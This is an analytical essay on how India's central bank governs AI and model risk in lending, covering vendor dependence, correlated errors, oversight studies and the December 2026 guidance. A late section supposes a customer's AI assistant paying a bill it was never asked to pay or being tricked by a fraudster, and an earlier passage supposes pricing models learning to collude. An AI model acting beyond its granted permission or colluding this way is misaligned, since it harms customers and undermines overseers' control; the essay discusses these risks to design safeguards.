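Suppose a cooperative bank subscribes to software that reads applicants' bank statements and recommends how much to lend.

1. A bank employee uploads a trader's statement to the software vendor.
2. The vendor's program sends the text to a foundation model and asks for the trader's monthly income.
3. The model's developer produces the answer on computers that it rents from a cloud provider.
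4. The vendor's program turns the income figure into a recommended loan.

The bank has a contract only with the vendor, so it may not know which foundation model the vendor uses or whether the vendor has recently switched to a cheaper one.

The developer can also change the model without the bank noticing. Say the trader earns 20,000 rupees in most months and 140,000 in the month of Diwali. The old version averages the whole year and estimates income at 30,000 a month. A new version treats the festival sales as a one-off and estimates 20,000. If the bank caps loan instalments at 30 per cent of income, the trader's maximum falls from 9,000 rupees a month to 6,000.

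Nobody at the bank or the vendor has changed anything, so neither has a record of a change. The bank sees only that traders are qualifying for smaller loans, which it could easily blame on a bad season.

A small bank can detect this without access to the model. It can keep 200 old statements for which employees have worked out the income by hand, and run them through the software every week. If three answers usually change and one week 40 do, the bank should call the vendor. It can also ask the vendor to stay on a fixed version of the model, though developers eventually retire old versions, and refusing every update would leave security flaws unfixed. In its June draft guidance on model risk, the Reserve Bank of India told lenders to consider the risk of such provider-driven updates.

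### When a supplier fails

In July 2024, ransomware hit C-Edge Technologies, which runs systems for cooperative and regional rural banks. The National Payments Corporation of India disconnected the company from its networks to contain the attack. Customers of about 300 small banks temporarily lost access to payment systems such as UPI, although the attackers had not broken into the banks themselves.

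Swaminathan's example in Business Standard was the CrowdStrike outage of the same month, when a faulty update to security software crashed computers around the world. The outage is a weaker warning for India, where few banks used the product and the RBI counted only ten banks and non-bank lenders with disruptions, all minor.

The same kind of failure could affect an AI service that many banks reach through the same vendor or cloud, although neither of these failures involved an AI model. In September 2026, Deputy Governor Rohit Jain warned that reliance on a few cloud, technology and AI providers could spread disruption through the financial system, according to ThePrint's *RBI sees common technology providers as financial stability risk* (2026).

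This can happen even if every bank chooses its supplier sensibly. Suppose a small bank's own computers are down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and a specialist supplier's are down 0.3 per cent, or about 26 hours. The bank should switch, because it would be more reliable. But suppose a shopkeeper keeps accounts at two such banks in case one fails. If the banks run their own systems and fail independently, both are down at the same time for less than an hour a year. If both use the supplier, they are down together for 26 hours, and the second account no longer works as a backup.

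The harm from an AI outage depends on what the bank uses the AI for. A bank can delay loan applications for a day or have employees assess the urgent ones. But it has to decide on payments right away, so if a fraud detector fails, the bank must either let them through with weaker checks or stop them.

### When lenders share an error

A model can misjudge borrowers for years before anyone finds out, while an outage is obvious. Jain warned that a common dependency could cause errors as well as disruption at many institutions, as Laransh reported in *RBI fintech risks* (2026).

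Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse a sound borrower 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse her is:

$$0.2^5 = 0.00032 = 0.032\%$$

If all five use the same model with the same data and cut-off, they all make the same mistake, and the chance of that is 20 per cent.

Many real cases would fall between these two. Suppose each lender has its own model, but all the models struggle with the same fifth of sound borrowers, perhaps because those people deal mostly in cash. Each lender wrongly refuses 60 per cent of this group and 10 per cent of everyone else, which still averages 20 per cent. The chance that all five refuse a borrower is then:

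$$0.2 \times 0.6^5 + 0.8 \times 0.1^5 \approx 1.6\%$$

| How the five lenders assess borrowers | Wrong refusals at each lender | Sound borrowers refused by all five, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20% | 32 |
| Separate models that struggle with the same people | 20% | about 1,560 |
| One shared model | 20% | 20,000 |

Each lender makes the same number of mistakes in every row, so an audit of one lender would find no difference between the rows. Only a comparison of decisions across lenders would show that the same people are being turned away everywhere.

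Sharing a model also removes two ways of correcting its mistakes. When lenders' errors are independent, one can profit by lending to a good borrower whom the others have refused. Her repayments then appear in credit bureau records, and the other lenders could learn from them. If all five refuse her, no lender makes that profit and there are no repayments to learn from.

The best argument for a shared model is that it may be more accurate. If it wrongly refused 10 per cent of sound borrowers instead of 20, people who apply to only one lender would be better off. But all five lenders would refuse the same 10,000 in every 100,000 sound borrowers, compared with 32 when the lenders' errors are independent.

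Indian lenders' errors already aren't independent, since many lenders consult the same credit bureaus, whose scores are a kind of shared model. The fair comparison is therefore with the second row of the table or something like it. New data could even make lenders' decisions less alike if each lender used different records.

What the lenders share also matters. Banks that rent computers from the same cloud provider may suffer the same outage but can still run completely different lending models. If they use the same foundation model to read bank statements, they may all mistake a gift from a brother for a loan, but each can still weigh debts differently. Sharing a vendor's finished credit score comes closest to the bottom row.

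Wrong approvals are the greater danger to the banks. If a shared model overrates delivery riders' ability to repay, for example, all five lenders will lend them too much and take the losses in the same year. In April Swaminathan warned that similar models, common datasets and a small set of vendors could turn individual vulnerabilities into correlated ones.

Neither he nor Malhotra cited a case in which AI had this effect on Indian lenders, so the risk remains a projection. It would also be hard to spot early. Deputy Governor Murmu warned in January that bias and other model limitations may emerge only as the technology is used more widely, according to Rediff's *RBI deputy governor flags cyber risk over volume of personal data* (2026).

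Credit bureaus could use records they already hold to look for applicants refused by several lenders. They log an enquiry when a lender checks an applicant, so they could count people with enquiries from several lenders and no new loan. If that number rose after a group of lenders adopted the same vendor's score, the RBI would have good reason to investigate. The count alone wouldn't prove the model wrong, because some of those people would be poor risks or would have changed their minds about borrowing.

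### When trading models react alike

Herding in markets works differently, because each sale changes the price that the other models use as input. Suppose five banks hold the same bond, and each bank's sale lowers the price by 1 percentage point. If bad news lowers the price by 2 per cent, and every bank's model is set to trigger a sale after a fall of that size, all five banks sell and the price ends up 7 per cent lower.

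Now suppose the models sell after falls of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 per cent. The first bank sells, which takes the total fall to 3 per cent. That isn't enough to make the second bank sell, so the selling stops.

This can happen even if the five banks use different models, which may behave alike if their developers trained them on the same price history or if the banks have similar limits on losses. But human traders herd too, and a model that buys when prices fall would steady the market.

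Part of this risk has already occurred. The Reserve Bank of India's FREE-AI report cites the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall that cut share values by nearly 1 trillion US dollars within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss that day. The crash is good evidence that automated selling can trigger more automated selling, but it is weak evidence about modern AI, because the programs involved were much simpler and weren't copies of one model.

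The report also cites a 2024 warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that AI could increase market correlations and dependence on common suppliers. Rabi Sankar, then a deputy governor of the RBI, expected herding to become a danger when AI trading models became widely used.

Models could also learn to collude. Suppose two lenders let AI set their interest rates, and whenever one model cuts its rate, the other soon matches the cut. Both models may learn to keep rates high, without any agreement between the lenders. The FREE-AI committee found little evidence that AI systems have colluded by themselves so far, but considered the theoretical risk significant.

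### Rights under the outsourcing rules

Banks covered by the Reserve Bank of India's *Master Direction on Outsourcing of Information Technology Services* (2023) should already have two of the three contract terms Malhotra asked for, the right to audit and a way out. The rules took effect in October 2023, and older contracts had to comply by April 2026 at the latest. For important IT services, a contract must include these terms:

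- The bank can audit the supplier and its subcontractors, and the RBI can inspect them.
- The supplier needs the bank's approval before it uses a subcontractor, and is liable for the subcontractor's performance.
- The bank can end the contract and move the work elsewhere in an orderly way.
- The supplier can't delete or alter the bank's data during the move, unless the bank or a regulator tells it to.

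The supplier must also report cyber incidents fast enough for the bank to tell the RBI within six hours of the supplier detecting them.

These are good terms, but the rules don't cover many small lenders, including regional rural banks, urban cooperative banks with deposits of up to 1,000 crore rupees, and the lowest regulatory tier of non-bank lenders. C-Edge served banks like these.

The rules also don't count as outsourced IT any software that a bank licenses or subscribes to, or fintech services that analyse bank statements or tax returns. A small lender's first AI purchase could easily be one of these. The cooperative bank in the example might therefore have no right under these rules to audit the software that misread the trader's income.

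The FREE-AI committee said that a bank isn't outsourcing when it runs a third party's AI model within its own operations, but is when a supplier uses AI to perform a service for it. The contract terms required for outsourcing don't explicitly cover AI. Two banks could use the same model and have different rights over it, depending on whether the bank or the supplier runs it.

The 3 December model-risk guidance closes part of this gap because it also covers the smaller lenders and makes them accountable for models they buy, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026).

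### Can a small bank enforce its rights?

A cooperative bank that pays a vendor 10 lakh rupees a year can't easily threaten to leave. The vendor may have no more bargaining power with a foundation-model developer. The vendor can't give the bank a right to audit the developer unless it has obtained that right itself.

Legal requirements help banks negotiate with vendors. A bank can tell a vendor that the RBI forbids it to sign a contract without an audit clause, and the vendor knows that its other clients must demand the same. Where the rules exempt the smallest lenders, those lenders have less paperwork but a weaker negotiating position, because they can't use that argument.

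Audits are also expensive. If one cost 20 lakh rupees, it would make little sense for the cooperative bank to pay for it alone, but 100 banks could share it for 20,000 rupees each. The Reserve Bank of India allows banks to pool audits this way and to rely on recognised certificates. A certificate may show that a supplier stores data securely, but it is unlikely to show whether the supplier's model is fair to fishermen, so each bank would still have to test the model on its own borrowers.

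An exit plan that relies on a second vendor may work well if one bank leaves, but if a shared supplier collapses, 200 banks may call the same replacement in the same week, a problem no single bank can fix. The second vendor might also use the same foundation model as the first, so switching would not remove a flaw in that model. A simple scorecard that the bank's own staff can run would be a cruder fallback, but it would be available immediately.

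The RBI requires each bank to assess its dependence on a few suppliers. A bank can list its own suppliers but can't see how many other banks use them. Rediff reported that Murmu noted in January that no single authority has a complete view. The RBI could get much closer to one by combining the AI inventories that Malhotra wants every institution to keep, if they name the foundation model and cloud provider behind each product.

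### Indian-built models and shared computing

The FREE-AI committee proposed that regulators and industry develop AI models for Indian finance and offer them as a public good. RBI subsidiaries or industry bodies could build base models for lenders to adapt. The committee argued that general models trained mainly on English and Western text may not work well in India's languages, and that relying on foreign providers could create systemic vulnerabilities.

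The committee suggested making some of these models small, each built for one language, one task and one field, such as answering credit questions in Marathi for small businesses. It also suggested adapting open-weight models, whose developers publish the internal numbers so that others can run their own copies. A bank or vendor with its own copy decides when to update it and can keep using it if the developer shuts down, but if many lenders use the same model, they will share its errors.

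For smaller institutions, the committee proposed "landing zones", shared computing facilities where a lender would pay only for what it used. It suggested an initial fund of 5,000 crore rupees for shared data and computing, plus 1,000 crore a year for five years. The total of 10,000 crore would be almost as large as the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme.

The larger proposals show little sign of progress. The RBI's Financial Stability Report of December 2025 still listed shared infrastructure and Indian financial models as recommendations, according to Informist's *Panel pitches for AI policy to provide regulatory guidance* (2025). In August 2026 Malhotra promised more work on common utilities, but his only examples were the two fraud tools, MuleHunter and the payments intelligence platform. He announced no fund, landing zone or Indian financial model.

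Shared computing looks safer than a shared model. It would expose small lenders to the same outages, but each could run a different model and make different mistakes. A common lending model would reduce dependence on foreign companies but move Indian lenders closer to the bottom row of the table. A common model for translating customers' questions would carry less risk, because a customer who gets a strange answer can ask again.

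## How the RBI turns the advice into rules

The RBI's model-risk guidance of 3 December 2026 turns much of Malhotra's advice into written expectations, including who should test and approve each model. As guidance, it has less legal force than the circular the RBI proposed in 2024. It also relies heavily on human reviewers, and in experiments people often miss a machine's mistakes.

### From credit models to all models

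The RBI started with loans. In August 2024 it published a draft circular, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit*, that would have bound lenders within three months of its final version and given them six months from that version to validate the credit models they already used.

In June 2026 the RBI issued a broader draft instead of finalising that circular. The draft covers models of every kind, from loan scoring to chatbots, and the RBI gave the public a month to comment. In its announcement, the RBI (2026) explained that institutions were using many more models, in many more kinds of decision, than before.

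The FREE-AI report came between the two drafts, in August 2025. The committee behind it, led by the computer scientist Pushpak Bhattacharyya, set out seven principles:

1. Trust is the foundation.
2. People come first, so AI should support human judgment and defer to it.
3. Responsible innovation is better than restraint, other things being equal.
4. AI should be fair.
5. Institutions that deploy AI are accountable for it.
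6. AI should be understandable by design.
7. AI should be safe, resilient and sustainable.

The third principle is the closest to Malhotra's call to accelerate. The committee also made 26 recommendations in six groups, and the June draft took up only some of them:

| Group | Recommendations | In the June 2026 draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (5) | Shared data and computing, a sandbox, funding, Indian models, AI in public digital systems | No |
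| Policy (4) | Adaptable rules, lighter compliance for AI that serves excluded people, a liability framework, a standing committee on AI | No |
| Capacity (4) | Training for institutions and for regulators, sharing of good practice, awards | Only expertise for the people who oversee models |
| Governance (4) | A board-approved AI policy, control of data, oversight of AI systems, approval of new products | Mostly |
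| Protection (5) | Consumer protection, cybersecurity, simulated attacks, fallback plans, incident reporting | Mostly, but without reporting incidents to the RBI |
| Assurance (4) | Inventories and a sector-wide register, audits, public disclosure, a compliance toolkit | Inventories and internal audit only |

The draft adopted most of the recommended controls but almost none of the recommended support. That is natural for a document about model risk, but it gave small lenders new duties before they had the shared computing that might have made those duties affordable.

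The liability recommendation might have done the most to speed up adoption. The committee wanted banks to remain liable for customers' losses, but it also wanted supervisors to be lenient about a first mistake if the bank had sensible safeguards and fixed the cause. The June draft makes banks accountable for every model's outcomes without offering that leniency, so a cautious bank may decide it is safer not to start an AI project.

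### The final guidance and the June draft

EconoTimes reported these main points of the final guidance:

- Institutions answer for the outcomes of every model they use, including those they buy.
- The board approves a framework for managing model risk.
- Institutions arrange independent validation of a purchased model, even if the vendor has already certified it.
- They sort models into risk tiers and review the tiers at least once a year.
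- A board committee approves the models in the highest tier.
- People can intervene in an AI system, override it, suspend it or switch it off.

All six match the June draft, as does the list of institutions covered. EconoTimes reported no changes between the two versions, but its account is a short summary, and the RBI may have altered finer points. The more detailed provisions below come from the draft.

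### One purchased model from start to finish

Suppose the cooperative bank from the earlier example wants to buy the software that reads bank statements and recommends how much to lend. Under the Reserve Bank of India's June draft, the bank should first write down why it wants the software and how it will use it. It should also check the vendor's credibility, the soundness of the method and the quality of the data. The contract should give the bank enough technical documentation to test the model, give both the bank and the RBI audit rights, and set out arrangements for continuity and exit.

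The bank then records the software in its inventory, along with its owner, developer, validator and approver, its intended use, its risk tier and the other models it depends on. The bank shouldn't use any model missing from the inventory. The dependencies listed could include the foundation model the software is built on, if the vendor names it. If a vendor discloses too little about an AI model, the bank should reduce the risk another way, for instance by restricting what employees use it for.

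The risk tier depends on how much the model matters to the bank and its customers, how hard it is to understand and, for AI, how far the bank relies on it to act alone. A low score on one factor shouldn't cancel out a high score on another. Suppose the bank rates each factor from 1 to 5 and gives the software 5 for importance, 2 for complexity and, because an employee signs off every loan, 2 for autonomy. The average is 3, a middling risk, even though the model influences every loan the bank makes. Using the highest score would avoid this, but it would put many more models in the top tier.

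The model then goes to a validator who didn't develop it and doesn't own or use it. The validator examines the model's data, assumptions, design and results, and checks whether it suits this particular bank.

A small lender will struggle most with the results. Suppose the bank tests the software on a year of its own loans, 80 of which defaulted out of 2,000, and measures an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With so few defaults, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.63 to 0.77. Adding payment records to conventional data raised the AUC by 0.07 in Rishabh's study of Indian merchants, so the bank's margin of error is about as large as the improvement it hopes for. If the bank has kept the statements, testing on several years of loans would narrow the range.

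If the software is in the top tier, the Risk Management Committee of the Board has to review the validation report and approve deployment. The committee can approve a model with exceptions if it records its reasons and sets a deadline for fixing the problem. For example, it might accept the software for traders but have employees check every fisherman's income by hand until the vendor corrects how the software treats seasonal earnings.

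Once the software is running, the bank should monitor whether it still works as intended and whether new applicants still resemble those in the training data. The yearly review of the tier is also important, because a bank can come to rely more on a model without anyone deciding to. For example, if employees have stopped questioning the software's recommendations, the autonomy score of 2 is out of date.

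The bank should assess the impact of any change before making it, and repeat validation and approval if the change is material. This works well for changes the bank makes itself, but if the developer of the foundation model releases a new version that treats Diwali sales differently, the bank can't assess the impact in advance unless someone warns it. The draft's minimum contract terms don't include notice of such updates, so a sensible bank would add that term itself.

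The bank also needs a fallback, such as manual assessment, in case the software fails. When it retires the software, it should keep the model's inventory entry and documentation for at least ten years. These records would help an investigator who discovers in 2033 that the software was unfair to fishermen in 2028. They might not be enough to reconstruct why a particular fisherman was refused, because the bank may have had to delete his bank statement by then.

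### The speech's five priorities in the draft

| Malhotra's priority | What the June draft expects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of all AI, including AI inside vendors' products | A list of all models, whether active, in development or retired | How a bank finds out that a vendor has added AI to a product it already uses |
| Board-approved policies and clear accountability | A board-approved framework and limits on model risk, with the institution accountable for outcomes | Whether AI gets a policy of its own or shares one with spreadsheets |
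| Ability to explain decisions that matter to customers | Higher standards of explainability for models with a significant effect on customers | The standard itself, which each institution sets |
| Attacks and stress tests before deployment and at intervals | Tests with abnormal and hostile inputs, and simulated attacks, especially on chatbots and generative models | How often to repeat the simulated attacks |
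| Meaningful human oversight | People with the expertise and power to override, suspend or shut down a model | How many of a model's errors reviewers should catch |

The draft covers all five priorities. The RBI published it seven weeks before the speech, so Malhotra was largely restating existing proposals. The last column mostly contains matters that a principles-based regulator deliberately leaves to each institution, because a large bank and a village cooperative shouldn't run the same tests. But if each institution chooses its own standard of explainability, supervisors will find it hard to show that any of those standards is too low.

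### Does a refused borrower get reasons?

Under the June draft, a bank should be able to explain a model's outputs "to the extent required for the business process", but the draft doesn't give a borrower who is refused a loan the right to know why. If a model can't be fully explained, the bank can still use it with extra safeguards, such as validating it more often and checking its outputs before anyone relies on them.

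The RBI's conduct rules give bank customers the right to reasons for a refusal, and the guidance should make those reasons more likely to match what the model did. The draft conduct rules for non-bank lenders include no duty to give reasons, so a non-bank lender could keep a good explanation of every refusal on file without showing any to the people it refused.

A borrower might not learn that a model was involved in a loan decision. The draft calls for customers to know when they are dealing with an AI system and to have the option of switching to a person, but these terms apply to models that interact with customers, such as chatbots. They may not cover a scoring model whose result is passed on by a loan officer.

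The draft expects complaint systems to handle grievances about consumer-facing models. It also says that an institution "should not use any model that harms consumer". Read literally, this would rule out every lending model, since each refuses some people who would have repaid and approves others who end up with a debt they can't pay. The RBI presumably means harm that the bank could reasonably have avoided, but the sentence doesn't include that limit.

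### Reviewing, overriding and switching off

The June draft permits both of the main ways for people to oversee an AI system. With a human in the loop, an employee approves each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while an employee watches and can step in.

Whether people should review an AI's decision before or after it takes effect depends on how much time there is and whether a mistake can be undone. An employee can review a loan recommendation before the bank replies to the applicant. A UPI payment takes only a second or two, so people can review the fraud detector's decision only afterwards. That is good enough if the detector wrongly blocked a payment, because the customer can try again, but not if it let a payment through to a thief.

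The choice of which decisions to review also matters. If a bank has employees check only the loans that its model recommends, they will catch some bad loans but never notice good applicants the model refused. Reviewing a random sample of refusals would expose those errors, though it would take some of the employees' time.

An override reverses one decision, while a shutdown stops the model altogether. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) put the shutdown provision in its headline. Although this provision is the easiest part of human oversight to write down, it is one of the hardest to use well. An employee who suspects on a festival day that the fraud detector is malfunctioning has to weigh the damage it may be doing against the certain disruption of switching it off. She is more likely to act if the bank has tested a fallback and decided in advance what would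 justify a shutdown, such as a tenfold jump in blocked payments within an hour.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

The RBI's final guidance covers automation bias (the tendency to accept what a machine suggests), excessive reliance on automated results and reviewers' fatigue, according to EconoTimes.

In the experiment closest to lending, having a professional make the final decision did not prevent discrimination. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a European Commission study, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) had 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair.

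Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Loan officers face a further disadvantage because they may wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults, and they never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

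Reviewers who override an algorithm can also make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked.

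One encouraging case from real work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made some of the computer's risk scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information, including what the caller had told them.

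Together, these studies suggest that a reviewer is most useful when she has relevant information that the model lacks. A loan officer who has visited the tailor's shop can tell that the software's estimate of her sales is wrong, but an officer who sees only the software's summary of her bank statement has little basis for disagreeing with it. AI lending is cheap largely because officers don't make these visits, so a bank usually can't have both cheap assessment and a well-informed reviewer for every loan.

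An uninformed reviewer may add more errors than she removes. Suppose a bank pays her to check a model's 200 loan recommendations a day, 10 of which are wrong. She catches 3 of the 10 but also overturns 3 per cent of the 190 correct ones, which creates about 6 new errors. The total rises from 10 errors to about 13.

Her review can also reduce the number of errors. If she spends her day on the 20 cases where the model is least certain, and 6 of the 10 errors are among them, she might catch 4 and spoil only 1 of the 14 correct decisions. The total would then fall from 10 errors to 7. This approach misses errors in cases where the model is confident, so the bank still needs to sample the rest.

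When reviewers see the AI's advice also matters. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, for example by having them decide before seeing it. These designs reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did. But people most disliked the designs that worked best, and a bank under pressure to cut costs may drop them for being slow.

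Under the June draft, a bank should periodically review overrides, incidents and near misses. An override rate is hard to interpret by itself, because a rate of 1 per cent could mean that the model is excellent or that the reviewers aren't checking carefully. A better check is to add some applications with known errors to the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch. If they catch only 2 in 20, the bank has very little oversight, even if a reviewer signs off on every loan.

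### What "should" means

The RBI's directions bind the institutions they cover, and it can fine an institution that breaks them. Guidance sets out what the RBI regards as good practice. The wording of the two drafts on model risk shows how far the RBI moved from the first form towards the second:

| | August 2024 draft | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Circular under named statutory powers | Guidance "intended to assist" institutions |
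| Typical verb | "shall" | "should" |
| Scope | Credit models | All models |
| Deadline | In force within three months, with existing models validated within six | None |

The RBI widened the scope of its guidance but made it less binding. This trade-off is reasonable because binding rules for every model at every lender would have been very hard to follow, but it means a bank that skips a step isn't necessarily breaking the law. Under the draft, binding directions, such as the outsourcing and conduct rules, override the guidance where the two conflict.

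Institutions still have reason to follow the RBI's guidance because the RBI also inspects them. An inspector can compare a bank's practice with the guidance, record weaknesses and press the bank to fix them by a set date. If the bank refuses, the RBI can use its statutory powers to issue a direction to that bank, and ignoring the direction would be a breach. After a serious failure, a bank that had skipped validation would also struggle to argue that it had managed its risks properly.

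Industry advisers already treat the draft as more than a suggestion. DSCI's *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026), from an Indian industry body for data protection, changed the draft's "should" to "must" when describing vendor contracts, and encouraged members to comment before the framework "is enforced". Uniqus' *Model built or bought, the risk is still yours*, from a consulting firm, predicted that institutions that cannot show their models are sound would face growing constraints from regulators and boards. Both organisations have an interest in banks taking the guidance seriously, but they are probably right about large banks that inspectors visit regularly. The draft's softer wording may matter more at small non-bank lenders, which have less contact with supervisors and fewer people to read the guidance.

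The final guidance allows for further AI-specific requirements but sets no timetable, and Malhotra said in September that the RBI was still working on a comprehensive AI governance framework. The obvious candidates for new rules are the FREE-AI recommendations that the June draft left out. Of these, incident reporting would probably add the most, because under the draft a bank reviews its own near misses. If a vendor's software misreads fishermen's income at one bank, the vendor's other clients may each have to discover the fault themselves.

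### Is a spreadsheet a model?

The June draft's definition of a model covers much more than AI. It can include anything that takes in data, applies a method or rule, and produces a result that materially affects decisions, whether or not the bank calls it a model. The RBI gives the example of a spreadsheet that calculates interest rates from a borrower's credit score and collateral. The fixed rule that holds transfers above 50,000 rupees would probably count too. Vinod Kothari's *RBI’s Draft Model Risk Management Guidelines, 2026*, written for non-bank lenders, presents this breadth as one of the main things they need to know.

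The objection is that banks will spend their effort on paperwork for harmless tools. If a bank finds 300 such spreadsheets and rules and needs two days to list, document and validate each one, the work will take 600 working days, or two to three employees for a year. Those employees could have been testing the AI system that decides on loans.

There are two good reasons for the broad definition. A wrong formula in a pricing spreadsheet can overcharge thousands of borrowers, just as a neural network can. And a definition limited to AI would give banks a reason to describe their AI as something else, and would start arguments about where statistics ends and AI begins. Chartis Research's *The RBI's Enterprise-wide MRM Principles* welcomed the breadth and called the framework one of the most comprehensive that any banking regulator has issued.

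The risk tiers are meant to match the amount of checking to the risk, so that a simple tool gets a brief check and a lending model a thorough one. Whether this works depends on inspectors. If an inspector criticises a bank for a missing spreadsheet but never for putting a tool in too high a tier, the bank will soon document everything to the same standard.

### The cost for small lenders

The guidance applies to cooperative banks and the smallest tier of non-bank lenders as well as to State Bank of India. Under the June draft, institutions should act in proportion to their size, complexity and risk, but validation costs almost the same regardless of the number of loans.

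If validating a lending model costs 5 lakh rupees a year, a lender that makes 10 lakh loans a year pays half a rupee per loan, while one that makes 2,000 pays 250 rupees. That is well over the 100 rupees that the automated assessment cost in the earlier example. Adding 250 rupees per loan to that example lowers the break-even default rate from 13.6 to 11.8 per cent. Small lenders, which often serve people whom large banks ignore, would then go back to refusing some of the borrowers whom cheap assessment had made profitable.

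The draft makes this worse by saying that the board's risk committee should give purchased models enhanced oversight, whatever their risk tier. Small lenders buy nearly everything, so their committees would have to oversee trivial products that a large bank could build itself and leave to a manager.

Letting small lenders share the work of validation would be better than exempting them, because their customers need as much protection from a bad model as anyone else's. Fifty banks that use the same software could hire one expert to examine its design, and each could then run a cheaper test on its own borrowers. Under the draft, institutions can't rely on the vendor's certificate alone, but they aren't forbidden to hire an outside expert together. The RBI could make this easier by stating that it accepts shared validation, as it already accepts pooled audits of IT suppliers.

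### AI agents that act for customers

Suppose a customer asks an AI assistant on her phone to look through her monthly spending. The assistant notices that her electricity bill is due and pays it, although she never asked it to move money. If the bill had been fake, her bank would have seen a payment made with her genuine credentials.

Deputy Governor Swaminathan used a similar example in a speech the RBI published on 7 December, four days after the guidance. He asked how a bank's monitoring could tell a payment the customer wanted from one her agent made without her intending it, according to Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026). He said banks would have to think beyond conventional model governance.

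The June draft does little to address a customer's AI assistant because it covers models that an institution uses. The assistant belongs to the customer, or to the technology company that runs it, so the bank can't validate it or send it to the risk committee. The draft handles a bank's own agents better, since it treats autonomy as a reason for a higher risk tier. But reviewing outputs after the fact still works badly for an agent that takes ten steps in a row, because it may have sent the money at the third step, before anyone reviews its work.

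Swaminathan wants institutions to set limits on what an agent may do, enforce them and let customers monitor, restrict or withdraw the permission. A bank can enforce such limits without understanding the agent. The tailor could allow her agent to pay three named cloth suppliers a total of up to 5,000 rupees a week until the end of March. The bank would refuse any other payment, even if a fraudster had tricked the agent into attempting it. The most she could lose would be 5,000 rupees a week, paid to suppliers she already trades with.

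This protection has a drawback, because an agent that can pay only three suppliers can't take advantage of a bargain from a fourth. Customers may set loose limits to avoid the nuisance, much as people click through privacy notices. Limits also don't determine who bears the loss when an agent stays within its permission but makes a mistake, such as ordering the same cloth twice. Swaminathan said that institutions remain responsible for the consequences when they delegate tasks to technology. That covers a bank's own agents, but it doesn't establish whether a customer, her bank or the company that supplied her assistant should bear the loss.

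Rules on payments, authentication and liability seem a better place to cover customers' agents than model-risk guidance, but the gap will remain until the RBI writes those rules.

### Singapore and the European Union

Singapore's approach is similar to India's. In November 2025 its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. They call for board oversight, an inventory of AI systems, an assessment of each system's importance and controls throughout its life. The main differences are that they cover only AI, while the RBI covers every kind of model, and that they explicitly include AI agents. Breaking the guidelines isn't an offence, but MAS considers how well an institution follows them when it assesses that institution's risk. Indian supervisors could give provisions that say "should" practical force in much the same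 way.

The European Union relies on a binding law, the AI Act, which classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. High-risk systems require human oversight, record-keeping and testing, and breaches can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them to as late as December 2027. The delay suggests that binding rules on AI aren't easy to put into practice, even for a regulator with far more resources per bank than the RBI.

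A refused European borrower already has a stronger claim to an explanation under older data-protection law. A mobile phone company had turned down an Austrian customer for a contract of 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the EU's highest court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The RBI's conduct rules only require an Indian bank to give the reasons it considers the main ones.
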